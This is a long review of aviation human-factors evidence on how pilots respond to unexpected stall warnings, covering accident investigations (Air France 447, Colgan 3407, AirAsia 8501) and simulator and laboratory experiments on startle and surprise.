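The stall warning sounded on nine of the thirteen flights. One warning followed a distinct control input. The others sounded because turbulence briefly pushed the angle of attack past the threshold, which happens easily at cruising speed. Crews noticed the warning and were surprised by it, and many thought it inconsistent with everything else they could see. The BEA accepts that these flights did not need a forceful response as long as the speed, attitude and thrust stayed the same. It therefore expects other crews to ignore a brief stall warning, as the crew of flight 447 ignored the first one. It does not say that it expects other crews to repeat the long pull that followed, and the thirteen flights give little reason to expect that.

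The flights probably ended safely because the correct first response does not depend on a correct diagnosis. Holding the cruise attitude and thrust is usually enough until the ice clears, so a crew could misunderstand the failure throughout and still land safely. The crews who coped were also surprised, so surprise alone was not enough to cause a dangerous response.

Seven crews took a risk by switching an autopilot back on during the event. In two of those cases, the two speeds that agreed with each other were both false. An autopilot working from a false low speed can move the controls in ways that do not suit the aircraft's real speed.

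The closest precedent for the first pull on flight 447 is the TAM flight of 12 November 2003, which the BEA kept separate from the thirteen because it had no crew report. At least two of the A330's probes iced up at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. This set off the stall warning several times, and they reacted by pushing hard. Over four minutes, the load on the aircraft swung between almost twice normal gravity and slightly below zero, low enough to lift anyone not wearing a seat belt out of their seat. The altitude still varied by less than 600 feet.

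The BEA cites this flight as another example of startle. There is no account from the pilots, so the evidence of startle is the size of their control inputs, and pilots who seldom fly by hand at high altitude might overcontrol without being startled. The flight is better evidence of how crews can differ in their response to a warning. Both crews began with the wrong action, but the TAM pilots reversed theirs when the warning sounded.

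### Colgan Air 3407

Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 twin-engined turboprop, crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York, on the night of 12 February 2009, less than four months before flight 447. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died. The captain was the pilot flying, with the autopilot on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events from the flight recorders.

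| Seconds from the stall warning | Event |
|---|---|
| −18 | The low-speed marker starts to rise on the speed displays |
| 0 | The stick shaker activates at 131 knots and the autopilot disconnects |
| 0.4 | The control column moves back |
| 1.4 | The captain adds power, but less than the procedure requires |
| About 7 | The stick pusher, which pushes the column forward in a stall, activates for the first time |
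| About 13 | The stick pusher activates again |
| About 23 | The stick pusher activates a third time |
| About 25 | The aircraft hits a house |

The stick shaker activated when the aircraft was still 20 to 22 knots above its stall speed, instead of the usual five to seven. The crew had set a switch for icing conditions, which triggers the warning at a speed 15 knots higher to allow for ice on the wings, but they were using landing speeds meant for a wing without ice. When investigators tried the recovery in a simulator, it took no exceptional skill.

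The captain instead pulled with a force of 37 pounds. The angle of attack rose from 8 to 13 degrees, and the wing stalled. He then pulled against the stick pusher each time it activated, with forces of 41, 90 and then 160 pounds. The column never moved forward of neutral after the warning. The FAA's *Colgan Findings* (2022) concludes that these inputs caused the stall, and adds that the wreckage showed no evidence of an earlier structural, engine or system failure.

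According to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, the investigators judged the captain's inputs consistent with startle and confusion, and thought his history of training failures may have played a role. Slides from an NTSB presentation state more directly that he reacted with "startle and confusion". In the NTSB report, however, the investigators were more cautious about his first pull on the column. The column moved within a second of the warning, so his hands were probably on or near it. The investigators could not determine whether he had been resting them there lightly and grabbed the column roughly when the shaker startled him. They also considered a sensory illusion, because slowing down can feel like the nose dropping, but the deceleration was too weak to explain what he did.

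The timing fits a startle fairly well. Martin and colleagues say a person needs more than half a second to process a new stimulus consciously, and the column moved after four-tenths of a second. The reflex also bends the elbows and curls the fingers, which could explain an initial jerk on the column if the pilot was already holding it. It could hardly explain a pull of 160 pounds more than 20 seconds later, though the stress that follows a startle might. The whole sequence was shorter than the 30 seconds for which Martin and colleagues say a strong startle can impair a person, so startle could have affected this captain from the warning to the impact, which cannot be said of the pilots of flight 447.

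But the trouble began before the warning. The speed fell by 50 knots in 21 seconds, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the altitude. For 18 seconds the displays showed the speed closing on the low-speed marker, and neither pilot reacted. The first officer was busy with the landing gear, the radio and the flaps. The NTSB could not establish where the captain was looking. Its formal statement of probable cause names his inappropriate response to the stick shaker, and the contributing factors are

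- the crew's failure to monitor the speed;
- their conversation about matters unrelated to the flight;
- the captain's poor management of the flight;
- the airline's procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions.

Startle is not among them.

The first officer did not correct the captain, call out the stall or push the power levers further forward. About seven seconds after the warning, she retracted the flaps without an order from him and then told him so. According to SKYbrary, startle usually affects one pilot and leaves the other able to act, but this helps little if the other pilot has also lost track of what is happening.

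Another Colgan crew made the same mistake with the same switch on a night approach to Burlington, Vermont, and also did not expect the stick shaker. That captain recovered and landed without further incident. The comparison with the Buffalo accident is limited because she was already flying by hand and did not have to take over from an autopilot. Her crew had also presumably heard about the Buffalo accident, which happened earlier.

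### AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014 an AirAsia A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board. The first officer was flying and the captain was monitoring. The trouble started with the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. It had failed 23 times without a lasting repair, according to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*.

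On this flight the fault appeared four times in about fifteen minutes. The crew followed the instructions on the fault display the first three times. After the fourth, the flight recorder stored a different pattern, similar to one from three days earlier, when an engineer had reset the circuit breakers of two flight-control computers on the ground. The same captain had been in the cockpit that day. He may have tried the same reset in flight, in which case the crew caused the emergency themselves. Both computers lost power, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the controls went into a reduced mode without stall protection.

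The rudder moved 2 degrees to the left and the aircraft began to roll. Nobody moved a sidestick for nine seconds, during which the aircraft banked to about 54 degrees. The first officer then rolled it almost level, but it banked steeply again. He was also pulling back on his sidestick, and the aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet per minute. The stall warning started 34 seconds after the disconnection, paused once for a second, and then sounded until the end.

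The captain's stick moved for two seconds at 19 seconds and again at 31, and continuously from 45 seconds onwards. At 57 seconds the aircraft reached 38,500 feet with a bank angle of 104 degrees. It then fell, and by about 29,000 feet the wings were level, but the angle of attack was around 40 degrees. The first officer's stick stayed mostly at full nose-up until the recording stopped, three minutes and 51 seconds after the disconnection.

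The Indonesian investigators listed five contributing factors, and startle is not one of them. The factors cover the cracked solder joint behind the fault, the maintenance that failed to fix it, the electrical interruption and what the crew did. None attributes the crew's actions to a mental state. AVweb reports that the investigators also found that the captain gave "ambiguous commands" and did not take over the controls. He had more than 20,000 flying hours. His A320 course had included stall recovery in the reduced mode, with a demonstration at high altitude, although he had not done upset recovery training in the A320. Judging by his hours and training, he was much better prepared for a stall than the copilots of flight 447.

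The nine seconds without any input are the clearest delay in these three accidents, and a flinch is far too short to explain them. The first officer may have frozen, or he may have been watching the captain deal with the fault and taken time to notice that the autopilot was off. The recorded inputs fit either explanation. He also kept pulling back for much longer than one startle could explain, as the pilot flying did on flight 447.

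The delay varied widely among the three accidents. The Colgan captain moved the column in less than half a second, the pilot flying on flight 447 responded almost at once, and the AirAsia first officer took nine seconds to respond. All three then raised the nose, so a faster reaction would not by itself have helped any of them.

### Older accidents with false speeds

Pilots also misread stall warnings in accidents that had little to do with a sudden shock. The BEA summarises three such accidents in which blocked probes or sensors gave false readings. On a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 in 1974, the crew had not switched on the probe heating, and the displayed speed climbed to 405 knots. When the stick shaker activated, they mistook it for the shaking caused by excessive speed and tried to slow down, and the aircraft stalled. The BEA suspects the same confusion between too fast and too slow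 on flight 447.

In February 1996, the captain of a Birgenair Boeing 757 noticed during the take-off run that his airspeed display was not working. He continued because the copilot's display was working. During the climb, the captain's display showed 350 knots. The autopilot used that reading and raised the nose, while the autothrottle reduced power. Overspeed and stall warnings then came on together. Although the captain had known before leaving the ground that his display was faulty, the crew never discussed the procedures for false airspeed, and they did not recognise the stick shaker as a sign of a stall.

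Eight months later, the crew of an Aeroperú 757 spent about 30 minutes trying to make sense of their readings before they hit the sea. Maintenance workers had left tape over the static pressure sensors. The crew relied on altitudes the air traffic controller read out, without realising that those figures came from their own aircraft. No estimate of impairment after a startle comes close to half an hour. Landman's account of a pilot who cannot find a frame that fits explains these two accidents better than startle does, though continuing fear must have made the task harder.

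### How often pilots are surprised

For *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots about times when the automation did something they had not expected. Each pilot reported an average of about three such surprises a year, and few had serious consequences. In fewer than 10 per cent of the cases reviewed, the aircraft ended up in an undesired state, the industry's term for a position, speed or configuration that reduces the safety margin.

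If the reviewed cases were typical, this comes to fewer than one undesired state per pilot every three years. That rate is low for one pilot but adds up to a substantial number across an airline with thousands of pilots. The survey does not show how often pilots meet an unexpected stall warning, which is much rarer and more threatening than an autopilot that levels off at the wrong altitude. It also does not establish why the surprises happen, which researchers still dispute. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a field survey that followed *Automation surprise* in the same year, compared two competing explanations.

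Seven of the nine reports of false airspeed that Air France received before the accident mentioned a stall warning. After the accident, the airline searched its recorded flight data and found six more such incidents that no crew had reported through the safety system. The captains had written them up for the mechanics, but had left out the typical symptoms or described them incompletely. The reporting system had therefore missed six of the fifteen events, or 40 per cent, even though the autopilot disconnects and the speed readings drop sharply in this kind of failure. Pilots probably report subtler surprises even less often.

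The reports that did arrive were reassuring. The airline's safety officer for the fleet interviewed most of the pilots, whose accounts did not suggest an immediate risk, and in the autumn of 2008 Air France concluded that flight safety was not immediately affected. The BEA argues that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities were all reassured by the existence of a procedure and the absence of any large departure from the flight path, so they did not examine crews' repeated failure to use the procedure. That failure was one of the weaknesses that mattered on flight 447.

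### What the records leave out

Accident files are a biased sample, because an event enters them only if it ends badly. They can show how often pilots responded wrongly among flights that crashed, but cockpit and training designers need to know how often pilots respond wrongly among all flights with an unexpected warning. The two proportions can be very different. If 1 pilot in 50 pulls up at a stall warning, and only those pilots crash, every accident file will describe a pilot who pulled up, although the other 49 did not.

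The false-airspeed events allow a rough version of the second calculation. The BEA's 28 events, the TAM flight and flight 447 make 30, with one crash. If the other airlines missed as many incidents as Air France did, the real total would be nearer 50. So the chance that this failure ended in a crash was perhaps 2 or 3 per cent. This figure is uncertain because it depends on a single accident and on whichever airlines supplied data. It is also little help in estimating how many pilots made a dangerous first input but didn't crash. The BEA singled out the TAM flight because it resembled flight 447, and there may be others like it that nobody has looked for.

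Voluntary reports have a different bias. Pilots may not bother to report an event that went smoothly, and may prefer not to report one that went badly through their own fault. These tendencies distort the record in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is stronger. Recorded flight data avoid this bias but do not show whether a pilot was startled.

Surveys reach pilots who never filed a report, but they depend on memory, and frightening events are easier to recall than dull ones. Pilots also cannot report a surprise they should have felt but didn't, as when speed fell for 18 seconds without their noticing. Surveys of working pilots leave out those who died as a result of being surprised. Pilots also confuse "startle" with "surprise", so counting either word in their reports is a poor way to measure how often the reaction occurs.

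Attributions of startle are subject to selection bias because investigators look for a mental state when a pilot has done something hard to explain, but rarely ask whether a pilot who correctly lowered the nose was also startled. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether startled pilots make more mistakes than calm ones. Simulator experiments can record both correct and incorrect responses.

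## Simulator experiments comparing expected and unexpected warnings

In a simulator, researchers can give a pilot the same emergency twice, once with notice and once without, and compare the pilot's responses, but they have rarely done exactly this. Several well-known experiments lacked either an announced version of the emergency or a check that the pilots were surprised. Another changed both the emergency and the pilots' expectations.

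### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots for *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They chose three emergencies that airline pilots practise regularly: a stall, an engine failure and wind shear, which is a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The pilots faced each emergency both in the way that training normally presents it and in a way that it normally does not.

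According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency in its familiar form but frequently struggled or made critical errors in the unfamiliar forms. Diarra and colleagues report that the pilots also took longer to respond in the unfamiliar forms.

The pilots' perfect scores in the familiar version rule out the simplest explanation, that they did not know the procedures. Geven argues that ordinary drills do not teach pilots to recognise an emergency in the many forms it can take, and that people have to learn this. The copilots of flight 447 had a similar gap in their training for unreliable airspeed.

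The experiment is weaker evidence about surprise than it looks. A stall in an unfamiliar form is unexpected, but it also differs from the training version in its cues and timing, and it may be harder to handle. Pilots might have done worse even if Casner had told them that an unusual stall was about to happen. Separating surprise from unfamiliarity matters for deciding whether pilots need practice at being surprised or just practice with more kinds of stall, though it may matter little to an airline, since real emergencies tend to be both unexpected and unfamiliar.

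### A stall that nobody announced

*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) compared mathematical models of how a Boeing 737 behaves in a stall, so that airlines could use them in training simulators. The researchers added one surprise stall, which they later called one of the most valuable parts of the work.

The participants were 45 pilots from nine airlines, 18 of them captains. The researchers briefed them on the current nose-first recovery procedure, then asked each pilot to fly an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington with the autopilot on. They described it as a familiarisation flight and told the pilots to expect to break off the landing at 480 feet and climb away by hand.

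Before any pilot got that far, a tailwind at 2,100 feet built up to 74 knots within five seconds and the aircraft stalled. The researchers used such an extreme wind because they thought that with a milder one the pilots would notice the falling speed, or respond to the stick shaker, before the wing had fully stalled.

All 45 pilots recovered, but only 10 followed the procedure in full.

| Step of the recovery | Pilots who did it correctly (of 45) |
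|---|---|
| Held the nose down until the stick shaker stopped | 19 |
| Lowered the nose before rolling the wings level | 20 |
| Kept off the rudder pedals while the shaker was active | 23 |
| Did not try to escape the stall with thrust alone | 34 |

One pilot who followed the recovery procedure lost 610 feet and banked less than 15 degrees. Another, who started about 1,950 feet above the ground, applied full thrust and raised the nose, banked to 73 degrees, and lost about 1,700 feet. During the recovery he was saying "get the nose down, get the nose down", and afterwards he could not explain why he had been unable to do what he knew he should.

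His case is hard to explain with Landman's model, in which the right action becomes obvious once the pilot has the right frame. This pilot had apparently identified the stall but still did the opposite of what he was telling himself to do. He may have been acting out of old habit, because his response was close to the older full-thrust procedure.

All the pilots agreed that the event had surprised them, 37 strongly. But none of them flew the same stall when expecting it, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made these errors without the surprise. Schroeder and colleagues put much of the blame on years of practising the older procedure. Many of the pilots were also not proficient on their first training stall, when they knew what was coming, although with an instructor's help the average pilot reached the desired standard. Those training stalls were much gentler, with the speed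 falling by about one knot per second, so they are not a fair comparison with the surprise stall.

The scoring was also strict, and the event was ambiguous. The pilots encountered a wind shear, and adding thrust is a sensible first response to a sudden loss of airspeed. The researchers allowed for this by not penalising pilots who had applied full thrust before the stick shaker activated.

### How long pilots take to deal with a failed autopilot

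In *Automation in General Aviation*, a study for the FAA, Beringer and Harris (1997) timed pilots' responses to autopilot faults in a stationary simulator of a Piper Malibu, a single-engine aircraft often flown by one person. Twenty-nine pilots took part in the first experiment and 24 in the second, some of them in both. The work also appeared as a journal article in 1999.

The pilots thought the study was about using autopilots on routine flights. They flew a circuit between radio beacons, talked to air traffic control and looked out for other aircraft. Four faults occurred during the flight, which lasted a little over an hour. The second experiment included some of the most obvious and some of the subtlest faults.

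| Fault | Median time to first response | Median time to remedy | Slowest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft rapidly | 3.1 s | 3.1 s (autopilot off) | 43 s |
| Trim motor drives the nose down | 6.1 s | 16.1 s (circuit breaker pulled) | 160 s |
| Nose sinks slowly after a sensor fails | 12.5 s | 15.4 s (autopilot off) | 74 s |
| Attitude display drifts and the autopilot follows it | 34.8 s (first diagnosis) | 39.6 s (fault identified) | 265 s |

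The trim fault shows how a fairly quick response can still fail. Trim is an adjustment at the tail that holds the nose up or down without pressure on the controls. When the trim motor ran away, the autopilot at first counteracted it, which hid the problem. Most pilots then pressed the button that disconnects the autopilot, which was reasonable, but this stopped the motor only while they held the button. They had to pull a circuit breaker to end the fault. In the first experiment, where the motor drove the nose up, only 3 of 25 pilots held the button and then pulled the breaker. In the second, where it drove the nose down, 13 of 24 pilots either exceeded the aircraft's speed limit or were still descending fast within 100 feet of the ground when the simulator froze.

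A warning tone made no visible difference to whether pilots recovered. Half the pilots in the second experiment had a warning tone for the trim fault, and seven of the 13 failed recoveries happened with the tone on, but the groups were too small for a statistical test. In the first experiment, two pilots never heard the tone, possibly because they had lost some high-frequency hearing.

With the false attitude display, pilots leveled the aircraft after about 22 seconds on average but took 49 seconds to make a first diagnosis. They could see a faint horizon between the cloud layers and fly by it before they understood the fault. In this they were like the airliner crews who held their cruise attitude through a loss of airspeed without identifying it.

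Some of the slowest pilots delayed disconnecting the autopilot on purpose. When it rolled the aircraft too far in the first experiment, 18 pilots disconnected it without overriding it first, after an average of about 6 seconds. Ten others overrode it by hand while leaving it on, and took about 26 seconds to disconnect it. In interviews, some pilots described this as their usual strategy for mild faults. Aircraft owners have a practical reason to use it, because watching the fault gives them more information for the mechanic. On another roll fault, the pilots who used this strategy had done nearly twice as much recent instrument training as those who disconnected at once. A long response time is therefore poor evidence of surprise unless the experimenter also knows what the pilot was trying to do.

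Beringer and Harris did not run a version of the experiment in which pilots expected the fault, and they did not ask the pilots how surprised they were. After the first fault, most pilots probably suspected that more would follow. The pilots' response times are a useful measure of how long pilots take to notice and fix different faults, but we cannot tell from them how much of that time was due to surprise.

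### The same stall with and without notice

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) ran the best-controlled of these experiments, reported in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They designed it partly to fill gaps in earlier work. Casner and colleagues had a comparison condition but reported no check that the unfamiliar events surprised the pilots. Schroeder and colleagues checked for surprise but had no comparison condition. Landman and colleagues included a surprise check and a comparison condition, and tested each pilot in both conditions.

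The participants were 20 male airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours. To make the group more uniform, the researchers excluded pilots with glider, aerobatic or air force experience. (In Schroeder's group, 28 of the 45 pilots had aerobatic experience.) The pilots flew Desdemona, a simulator at the Dutch research institute TNO whose cabin can rotate continuously about three axes.

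Each pilot first had a 20-minute briefing, which included the FAA's stall recovery procedure, and then practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. They repeated the last stall until they could push the nose down fast enough to keep the stick shaker from activating. This took two or three attempts on average.

Before the pilots entered the simulator, the researchers misled them about the session. They said that the pilots would first recover from upsets and stalls, to help validate the simulator's aerodynamics, and then judge the realism of certain illusions that make pilots lose track of which way is up. The second part was made up so that the pilots would think they had finished with stalls. To make it believable, the researchers gave them a questionnaire beforehand about their experience of such illusions and mentioned that the simulator, Desdemona, was particularly good at producing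 them.

The test stall was almost the same as Schroeder's. A tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator moved the trim towards nose-up. No pilot noticed the trim change. One wing stalled slightly before the other, so the first wing would drop unless the pilot stopped the stall.

In the announced run, the pilots flew straight and level towards a river, knowing that they would enter a stall when they crossed it after three minutes. In the surprise run, they believed that the illusions had begun. The researchers asked them to start a climb over an airfield and to pay special attention to how the pitch change felt. About five seconds before the pilots reached the airfield, the researchers asked them for a rating on a motion sickness scale, which was fixed at the lower right of the cockpit beside the throttles. The stall began as the pilot turned to look at the scale.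 The researchers varied which run came first and found no significant difference between the two orders.

They scored each recovery from the recorded control movements, using four criteria based on the FAA procedure.

| Criterion | Met with notice (of 20) | Met when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic thrust before moving the controls | 11 | 6 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
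| Lowered the nose enough, and raised it gently enough, to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

All four differences were statistically significant after Holm's correction, which the researchers applied because running four tests raises the chance of a false positive. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by four, the next with 0.05 divided by three, and so on. The largest drop was in the number of pilots who began by lowering the nose (p < 0.001). The difference on the criterion for further warnings was only narrowly significant, with a p-value of 0.047 against a limit of 0.05. No pilot met more criteria when surprised than with notice, and five met three fewer.

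The average time to the first control response rose from 2.02 to 4.12 seconds. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.6 seconds for the difference, so the delay is well established for this group. The average height lost rose from 1,508 to 1,693 feet, but this difference is much less certain, with an interval of about 30 to 340 feet.

Every pilot recovered the aircraft in both runs, and none came near a critical safety limit. Recovery, measured from the pilot's first response, also took about the same time in both runs, 22.8 seconds with notice and 21.9 seconds without.

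### How much of this was surprise

On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' average rating of surprise rose from 1.4 in the announced run to 8.4 in the unannounced run. But the two runs also differed in where the pilots were looking, and this affects the response times most.

Landman and colleagues started timing when the tailwind began, before any stall warning. A pilot who expected a stall at the river could watch the speed and react as soon as it fell. A surprised pilot was reading a sickness scale beside the throttles, and would have needed time to look back at the displays even if he had expected the stall. The researchers accept that this distraction probably influenced the response times and the height loss. The extra 2.1 seconds therefore combine the effects of surprise and of looking away, and the experiment's design gives no way to separate them.

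Two seconds may still be a fair estimate of the time a distracted and unprepared pilot loses in an obvious stall. Several pilots said the distraction was very realistic, and pilots on real flights do look away from their displays. On Colgan 3407, the first officer was busy with other tasks while the speed fell. A two-second delay is small compared with the differences between faults in Beringer and Harris's experiments, where median response times ranged from 3 seconds to more than half a minute depending on how obvious the fault was.

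The order of the pilots' actions is harder to explain by their looking away, but the distraction may have contributed. A pilot who responds two seconds later probably finds the wing lower, and a pilot in a steep bank has a strong urge to roll first. The drop from 16 to 6 may also be less serious than it sounds, because a pilot failed this criterion by making a strong roll or rudder input within two seconds of starting to push. One pilot, whose inputs the researchers show in detail, failed by applying full roll control at the same moment as pushing the column fully forward. That error is less dangerous than pulling the nose up and holding it there, as the pilots did on flight 447, Colgan 3407 and AirAsia 8501.

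The trim result is less open to this objection, because pilots could use the trim at any point in the recovery, after looking back at the displays. Only three used it when surprised, compared with nine when they had notice. Together with the results on the other criteria, this means surprise itself probably disrupted the procedure to some extent, though I doubt the true effect on nose-first recoveries is as large as ten pilots in twenty.

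Lack of skill accounts for many of the errors. Even when the pilots knew what was coming and roughly when, they met only 46 of the 80 criteria (four for each pilot). When surprised, they met 20. Landman and colleagues conclude that their briefing and short practice session had not made the pilots proficient, and they cannot rule out that fully proficient pilots would resist the effects of surprise. They also cite a 2015 experiment by Ledegang and Groen, in which pilots who had not had a refresher found it hard to recover from a stall even though they did not have to react to a surprising event.

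### Errors without much fear

There is little evidence that the surprised pilots were more afraid, as would be expected if fear were the main cause of the errors. Their average anxiety rating was 4.1 out of 10, compared with 3.3 when pilots had notice of the warning, and the difference was not statistically significant. Heart rate rose by about 14 beats per minute in both runs.

This fits the frame account better than the fear account, but it does not show that fear is harmless. Heart rate data were available for only 15 pilots, and waiting for an announced stall may itself be stressful. The pilots also knew they were in no physical danger in the simulator. Landman and colleagues say that the high stress of a real upset could still severely affect a recovery.

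The surprise run also startled the pilots. Their startle ratings rose from 1.2 to 4.3, and their skin conductance, which increases with sweating, rose more than in the announced run. Surprise increased much more than startle did, but the errors cannot be attributed to surprise alone.

The pilots' answers about confusion are harder to reconcile with the frame account. The researchers asked whether the pilots had immediately known how to respond, and reversed the scores to measure confusion. The average was 3.5 out of 10 when the pilots were surprised and 2.8 when they had notice, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Most pilots seem to have felt that they knew what to do, although many then did it in the wrong order. Perhaps they misremembered, since they filled in the questionnaires only after both runs. Or perhaps, like the pilot in Schroeder's experiment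 who kept telling himself to lower the nose, they understood the situation before they could act on it properly. Some comments, however, support the frame account. One pilot had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch", and others said that believing a new part of the experiment had started took them out of "performance mode".

Neither surprise-stall experiment produced a lasting misunderstanding like that of the flight 447 crew. The instruments worked throughout, the stall was hard to mistake for anything else once the pilot looked, and every pilot recovered. Subtler autopilot faults came closer to producing one. In Beringer and Harris's first experiment, three pilots never diagnosed a slow pitch fault and flew by hand against an autopilot that was still on. The simulator evidence for lasting misunderstanding therefore comes mainly from faults that pilots found hard to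 see, in experiments that did not compare them with pilots who expected the faults.

In a 2018 interview with PsyPost, Landman said that the stall experiment "merely showed" the danger of ignoring the challenges of surprising situations. It did not establish whether pilots need to be surprised or stressed during training, and if so, how much. Later training trials examined these questions.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

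No exact replication of the stall experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the closest recent experiments address related questions. In July 2025, *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* varied how urgent an unexpected event was and how familiar the flight scenario was. Its participants were trainees, who may respond differently from airline pilots with thousands of flight hours. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues compared events chosen to cause different amounts of startle and surprise, rather than presenting the same event with and without notice.

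A replication would be most useful if it added a third run in which the pilots know that a stall is coming but are reading the sickness scale when it begins. If they responded about as late as the surprised pilots, looking away would explain most of the two-second delay. If they also rolled before lowering the nose, looking away would explain much of the drop from 16 pilots to 6 as well.

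## Experiments that separate startle from surprise

The unannounced stall in the experiment by Landman and colleagues caused both startle and surprise. Researchers can separate the two by startling people who know that a loud noise is coming, or by surprising people without a loud noise. The experiments so far suggest that a startle disrupts simple movements for a few seconds and thinking for up to about half a minute. Surprise has had little separate effect in these experiments, but most of the surprises used were easy to make sense of.

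### Loud noises in the laboratory

In 1960 the psychologist R. A. Sternbach used a pistol shot as the signal to press a button. Response times averaged about 0.95 seconds and ranged from 0.13 to 3.26 seconds. Thackray (1988) reports in *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, a review for the FAA, that heart rate and blood pressure rose more in the ten slowest people than in the ten fastest. One person in the slow group remembered knowing there was something to do but being unable to think what it was.

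Thackray and Touchstone (1969), in *Recovery of Motor Performance Following Startle*, used a continuous task because a single button press cannot show how long the disruption lasts. Thirty male students used a small stick to keep a drifting spot at the centre of a screen. Two minutes into a half-hour run, they heard a 115-decibel burst of noise through their headphones, which they had not been told to expect. Their tracking error rose by 65 per cent in the first five seconds and was still 16 per cent above its earlier level in the next five. It then returned to normal, and at one point was slightly lower than before the noise. More than half of the error in the first five seconds occurred in the first two, when the startle reflex itself may have jerked the hand.

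The students also pressed a button on the stick whenever they heard a sound, and they responded faster to the startling noise (0.40 seconds) than to ordinary tones (0.46 seconds). Thackray and Touchstone suggest that the reflex helps movements that resemble it, such as bending the thumb, and hinders those that do not. If so, a startled pilot might press a button on the control column promptly but still fly badly for several seconds.

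Thinking seems to recover more slowly than movement. In experiments by M. M. Woodhead, people matching symbols did worse for 17 to 31 seconds after a burst of noise. M. Vlasak found that a loud horn disrupted mental subtraction. Thackray and Touchstone reported in 1969 that this disruption lasted 15 seconds, but Thackray's later review gives 30 seconds.

*Rate of Initial Recovery and Subsequent Radar Monitoring Performance* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1983) describes the experiment that best isolates startle. Thirty students watched a simulated air traffic control screen for an hour until the radar failed. A noise behind them was the signal to turn around and start another task, pressing one of four keys to match a number on a display. Half of them heard the noise at 67 decibels, as they had in practice, and half at 104. Everyone knew that the radar would fail and that the noise might be loud,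 so the two groups were probably about equally surprised.

The startled students pressed their first key after 2.91 seconds on average, and the others after 2.84. But the startled students' times varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 second compared with 0.6, so an average delay can hide a serious effect on some people. On video, some of the startled students looked dazed, while others recovered almost at once and worked quickly. Nearly all the students who heard the quiet noise turned round slowly and deliberately.

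The startled students also averaged 3.1 errors in the first minute, compared with 1.9 in the quiet group. This is the main evidence that a startle can impair thinking for as long as a minute, but it is weak because Thackray and Touchstone counted errors by the minute, and the extra ones might all have come in the first ten seconds. Over the next four minutes, both groups averaged between 2.6 and 2.7 errors a minute. Unless tiredness raised these later counts, the first-minute difference came more from unusual accuracy in the quiet group than from extra errors in the startled one.

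Thackray's review gives a range of 17 to 60 seconds for impaired thinking, and the 60-second figure comes from this experiment. Diarra and colleagues base their estimate of 30 to 60 seconds largely on the same small group of studies. An upper limit of about 30 seconds has better support, so a single startle can explain even less of the four minutes on flight 447.

### How much people differ, and what surprise costs alone

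In the 1969 tracking experiment, Thackray and Touchstone picked out the students who did consistently well or badly after both noises. After the first noise, the error of the six best students hardly changed, while that of the eight worst almost doubled. The worst group's heart rates rose by 20 beats a minute, compared with 8 for the best. The worst group had also been less accurate before the noise. Vlasak also found that startle disrupted less proficient people more. This suggests that practice might protect against startle, though people who are bad at a task may differ in other ways.

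Surprise without startle delays a response only slightly if the person already knows what to do. In one experiment that Thackray describes, secretaries had to press a button near their typewriters when a buzzer sounded, which happened once or twice a week for six months. In the first month they took about 0.8 seconds, a third longer than when they expected the buzzer. In another, drivers braked after 0.73 seconds when they did not expect the signal and 0.54 when they did. Across such studies, unexpectedness added at most 22 to 35 per cent to the response time, although a buzzer with a single meaning does not require any reframing.

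In a field experiment, H. H. Ziperman and G. R. Smith startled 51 drivers by setting off an air bag or making the bonnet fly up while they were driving. The drivers found the air bag considerably more startling, but they turned the steering wheel slightly less after it, by an average of 72 degrees compared with 85 for the bonnet. They kept control of the car both times.

These results may not carry over to a cockpit. A burst of noise is harmless, and according to *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses*, researchers assume that harmless startles work through the same mechanisms as threatening ones but have smaller effects. Loud noises may not be a typical cause of startle in the cockpit either. Diarra and colleagues cite an analysis of American incident reports from 1994 to 2013, in which only 37 per cent of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus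 such as a loud noise. Thackray also limits the laboratory findings to what he calls the "shock phase" of an emergency. If the person's first response does not solve the problem, they enter an "evaluative phase" and judge whether they can cope, which a harmless noise does not require.

### Pilots in simulators

Martin and colleagues tested 18 type-rated pilots (those qualified on a particular type of aircraft) on approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator for *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots*. About a third of them showed considerable cognitive impairment after being startled. This agrees with the laboratory finding that startle affects some people badly and others hardly at all. The proportion is very uncertain because the sample was so small. If six of the 18 were impaired, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 59 per cent. The critical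 event was unexpected as well as startling, so the experiment does not separate startle from surprise.

Kinney (2018), in the thesis *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, came closer to separating startle from surprise by recording heart rate and eye movements. Students and general aviation pilots flew an engine failure and a stall in a stationary simulator, each once with notice and once without. Kinney and Kinney's supervisor, David O'Hare, published an article on this work in 2020.

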